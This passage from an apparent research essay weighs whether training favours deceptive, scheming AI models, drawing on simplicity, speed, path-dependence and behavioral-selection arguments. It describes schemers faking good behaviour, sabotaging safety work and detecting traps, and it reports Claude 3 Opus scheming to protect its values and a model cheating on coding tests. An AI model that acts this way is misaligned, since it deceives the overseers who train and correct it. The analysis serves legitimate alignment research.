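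A simple calculation shows what the weighted argument requires. Suppose there are 2²⁰ possible deceptive goals, about a million, and each makes a model c bits longer than the intended goal does. If each bit halves the probability, the odds of deception are

2²⁰ × 2^(−c) = 2^(20 − c) to 1

Deception is favored by about 1,000 to 1 if c is 10, and the intended goal is favored by the same margin if c is 30. Nobody has measured these quantities for a real network. One commenter asked what counting adds once we use weights, since the weights then determine the result.

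Carlsmith gives most weight to a looser version of the argument. Many goals would lead to deception, so we should take the possibility seriously unless we have a strong reason to think training avoids them all. Belrose and Pope answer that people could have made the same argument about overfitting. Their comparison shows that this kind of reasoning can fail badly, but not that training avoids deception. We know networks generalize because we can test them on new examples, but a deceptive model would try to pass such tests. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) gives the general form of these arguments, which includes the condition that we have no strong reason to expect the rarer outcome. Most of the dispute is about whether that condition holds.

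### The speed argument

A preference for short running time seems to count against deception:

1. A deceptive model has to reason about its strategy in ways that other models don't.
2. This reasoning uses computation that could otherwise improve its performance.
3. Training favors models that need less computation.

Carlsmith describes the extra reasoning a deceptive model has to do. It has to work out that good behavior serves its goal, and it has to keep checking whether it can safely stop behaving well. The checks are harder if developers set traps that look like real opportunities to misbehave. If the model also sabotages its work during training, it has to avoid getting caught.

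A capable model might work out its strategy once and store the conclusion. But that conclusion would be something like "do well in training", and gradient descent could then strengthen it and discard the original goal, making the model reward-seeking.

Carlsmith imagines a network that can perform 10,000 steps in sequence for each input. If the decision to behave well takes ten of them, it uses 0.1% of the network's computation. That fraction is a thousand times larger than the millionth of the parameters that a simpler goal saves, so Carlsmith tentatively concludes that the extra computation matters more than the saved parameters. However, a fraction of computation and a fraction of parameters have no common unit, and both effects may be too small to influence training.

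Algorithmic information theory has a standard way to put length and time on one scale. Levin's Kt complexity is

Kt(f) = the minimum of [length of p in bits + log₂(running time of p)]

over all programs p that compute f. One version of the speed prior multiplies a program's usual weight of 2^(−length) by 1/(running time), so doubling the running time costs as much as adding one bit to the program. Ten extra steps on top of 10,000 therefore add only log₂(1.001) ≈ 0.0014 bits.

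The table compares a deceptive and a non-deceptive model under different measures, using Carlsmith's figures of 50 bits saved and ten steps added.

| Measure | Benefit of the simpler goal | Cost of the extra reasoning | Favored model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description length | 50 bits | None | Deceptive |
| Kt | 50 bits | 0.0014 bits | Deceptive |
| Running time alone | None | 10 steps | Non-deceptive |
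| Share of the network's resources | 1 part in 20 billion | 1 part in 1,000 | Non-deceptive |

Adding running time to the measure isn't enough to rule out deception, because a logarithmic penalty hardly affects the result. A penalty on every step could reverse it.

### Does a fixed-depth network pay for running time?

The running time of a fixed-depth network doesn't depend on its weights, and weight decay penalizes large weights, not long chains of reasoning. Deception therefore puts such a network at a disadvantage only if it uses layers or units that the task needs. If the network has spare layers, or can reason about its strategy in parallel with the task, there may be no disadvantage. A reader of Mallen and Shlegeris's *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) pointed out that slowness can count against a way of thinking only if it lowers the reward, which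 would mean that speed isn't part of the prior.

Limited depth could still make deception harder to learn. Belrose and Pope argue that deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which would be poor at long chains of if-then reasoning. They add that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little with small changes in input, while a deceptive model has to change its behavior completely in response to subtle signs that it is no longer under test. Both points are plausible, but the bias toward smooth functions varies with the architecture and is best understood in the kernel regime. A model that writes out its reasoning also isn't limited to the steps in a single pass through its layers.

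Such models have a variable running time, so developers could penalize long reasoning. Hubinger expects this to help on easy inputs, where deception is extra work, but not necessarily on hard ones, where the model has to reason at length anyway.

Hubinger also doubts that developers would accept a strong preference for speed, because it seems to harm generalization. The evidence is double descent, in which test error rises as a network approaches the smallest size that can fit its training data, then falls as it grows further. In Hubinger's translation example, the smallest networks that fit the data had the worst test error. But a network of minimal size has few parameters as well as little computation, so the example doesn't isolate the effect of speed. Carlsmith also reports Rohin Shah's objection that current models don't fit all their training data.

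### Are minimal circuits free of deception?

If we search for an algorithm that has made good predictions in the past, we might find what Christiano (2018) calls a daemon, an agent that predicts well only because this serves its own goals, and that will stop predicting well when doing so no longer serves them. In *Open question*, Christiano asked whether the smallest Boolean circuit for a task would ever contain a daemon. Choosing the smallest circuit is an extreme case of the preference for little computation.

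It seems that training shouldn't favour a deceptive model if some of its gates work on the task and others on its strategy, because we could remove the strategy gates and get a smaller circuit that still does the task. But the two could be so entangled that no efficient procedure can separate them. In that case, a smaller circuit might still exist, but we couldn't prove this by constructing one.

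One counterexample uses a task that already involves an agent. The circuit has to predict what a person would say after thinking for n steps, for any n up to some maximum. An obvious design simulates the person for the maximum time and selects the answer from step n. A smaller design leaves out the selector and always uses the final answer. If the simulated person keeps the step-n answer on every input that could appear in training, the smaller circuit makes the same predictions there. On other inputs, the person could use the extra steps to choose a different answer. The claim is therefore false without restrictions, though we could exclude tasks that involve simulating an agent.

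*Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (Hubinger, 2019) gives another answer, using tasks that require learning. Suppose the fastest way to search for a model sometimes finds a deceptive one. We can combine many tasks into one task so varied that the smallest circuit has to carry out this search itself. The circuit then produces a deceptive model on at least one of the tasks. The argument works because the fastest search doesn't necessarily find the fastest model.

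This result assumes that a fast search sometimes produces deception and that the smallest circuit for the combined task does search, though a collection of specialized shortcuts might be smaller. The reasoning would also apply to any other property that a fast search sometimes gives its results, so we learn little from it about deception in particular. It does show that limiting a model's computation may not be enough to prevent deception if the model can itself learn.

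### The path argument

The simplicity and speed arguments compare finished models. They are most relevant if repeated training runs converge on the same solution, as networks do when they grok modular addition. Hubinger also considers the possibility that the result depends on the route. As evidence for this, Hubinger cites copies of the language model BERT that generalized very differently after fine-tuning on the same data. The argument for deception then concerns the order in which a model learns things:

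1. Early in training, a model pursues rough proxies for the intended goal.
2. It learns how training works before these proxies become accurate.
3. Giving it a long-term goal at that point improves its performance at once, because it now has a reason to use everything it knows about what training rewards.
4. Perfecting the proxies or a pointer would take many more steps, each with a smaller benefit.
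5. Once the model is deceptive, its performance no longer depends on which long-term goal it has, so training has little reason to change that goal.

For example, a model's initial goal might be to get gold coins in the current episode. If training removes the time limit from this goal, the model may satisfy its trainers now so that it can collect coins later.

The second premise is plausible for language models, which learn a lot about the world, including machine learning, before developers train them to act on instructions. But Carlsmith notes that developers can shape a model's goals before it understands its situation. Until it does, a model that gives up reward now for a long-term goal scores worse, and training pushes it away from that goal.

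Gradient descent may also be unable to make the change described in the third premise. It can't jump to a distant solution because each small change has to improve the model's performance. Carlsmith doubts that caring slightly more about the distant future would bring any of the benefits of deception. If the benefits appear only once the long-term goal and the strategic reasoning are both in place, this resembles sparse parity, where knowing part of the answer barely improves performance. Hubinger's argument assumes that the model already has the knowledge and planning ability for other reasons and lacks only the long-term goal. Carlsmith finds the objection fairly strong but doesn't rule out a gradual path, since networks have many parameters to adjust.

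Even if there is a path from the current model to a deceptive one, a non-deceptive solution may be closer. Training has already pushed the model towards the intended goal, and a model that wanted reward in the current episode would, like a deceptive one, make full use of its knowledge of training. Hubinger thinks models are unlikely to care about reward itself, because reward is hard to define in terms of the things a model deals with. Carlsmith counters that the model already has a concept of reward, and that many possible long-term goals would also be close to the model's original goal. It isn't clear which change would be easiest.

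The fifth premise may also be false. If a goal has no effect on performance, nothing keeps it fixed, and weight decay or other pressures could make it drift.

Measures of finished solutions, such as description length and running time, can't settle these questions because they don't capture whether learning can reach a solution through useful intermediate steps. In an online exchange with Bushnaq about the priors of neural networks, another researcher compared eyes with cameras. Evolution produced eyes because a series of useful intermediate forms led to them, not because they have a lower Kolmogorov complexity or a lower Kt than cameras. Probably no such series led to cameras.

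Bushnaq agreed that gradient descent changes the analysis. The volume bounds discussed earlier apply to Bayesian learners, which compare complete solutions. What gradient descent learns also depends on how much volume each building block of a solution occupies in the part of parameter space that training can reach at each stage. Leap complexity and the low-hanging fruit prior are attempts to describe this, but they come from toy problems and can't yet be used to estimate how likely deception is.

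### Which motivations does training select?

More recent work has moved away from the choice between an aligned model and a deceptive one. Mallen and Shlegeris propose predicting a model's motivations from how far each motivation leads to behavior that training reinforces, and from an implicit prior. This prior covers all other influences, including simplicity, speed and the effects of pretraining.

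They illustrate this with a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests it passes plus a score from another model. Three kinds of motivation can earn the maximum:

- **Fitness-seeking.** The model wants reward, or something closely tied to whether training reinforces it.
- **Scheming.** The model wants a later result, such as long-term power, and needs to survive training to get it.
- **A mixture of narrower motivations.** The model wants to pass tests in some situations, please the scoring model in others, and so on.

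The motivation that developers intend may not earn the most reward. If some tests are wrong, a model whose only goal is correct code earns less than one that also passes the faulty tests. Hubinger's analysis assumed that a perfectly aligned model would earn full reward, but when the reward is flawed, an aligned model is at a disadvantage even before we consider inductive bias.

Simplicity may favor fitness-seeking and scheming over a mixture of narrow motivations, because one general motivation can take fewer parameters than many narrow ones. Counting favors scheming over fitness-seeking. Speed may favor the mixture over both, and it favors fitness-seeking over scheming because a fitness-seeking model can skip the reasoning that connects reward to a distant goal. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) calls reward-seeking a natural hypothesis because the goal is simple and needs no such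 reasoning.

Schemers may also earn less than the maximum reward in practice, because they might deliberately do badly on safety research, or mistake a trap for a real opportunity and reveal themselves. And if a schemer only pursues reward during training, the parts of the network that would make it act differently elsewhere could gradually disappear, turning it into a reward-seeker.

Mallen and Shlegeris don't think training is certain to select the motivation that earns the most reward. Many current models probably finish reinforcement learning without ever trying some of the ways to cheat that would have earned more reward, so their behaviour stays closer to what they learned in pretraining. This could favour the intended motivations, which developers can make prominent by describing them in text that the model learns from.

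Two examples from existing models suggest that a model's motivations can depend on the context, whereas the simplicity and counting arguments usually assume one goal that applies everywhere. Mallen and Shlegeris report that Claude 3 Opus, a language model made by Anthropic, rarely schemes overall, but does so in some situations to protect animal-welfare values and in others to protect its commitment to avoiding harm. They also mention a model trained by Anthropic researchers that tried to cheat on coding tasks but behaved well in conversation. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes the misalignment of current models as still somewhat incoherent, but increasingly like fitness-seeking.

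This trend fits the prediction that training favors motivations close to reward, but it doesn't show that models can implement reward-seeking more efficiently than scheming. Current models may lack the abilities that successful deception requires, and successful schemers would be hard to detect. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* acknowledges that a model's motivations might change when it reflects on them, which the selection model doesn't describe. Such changes could matter more in capable systems.
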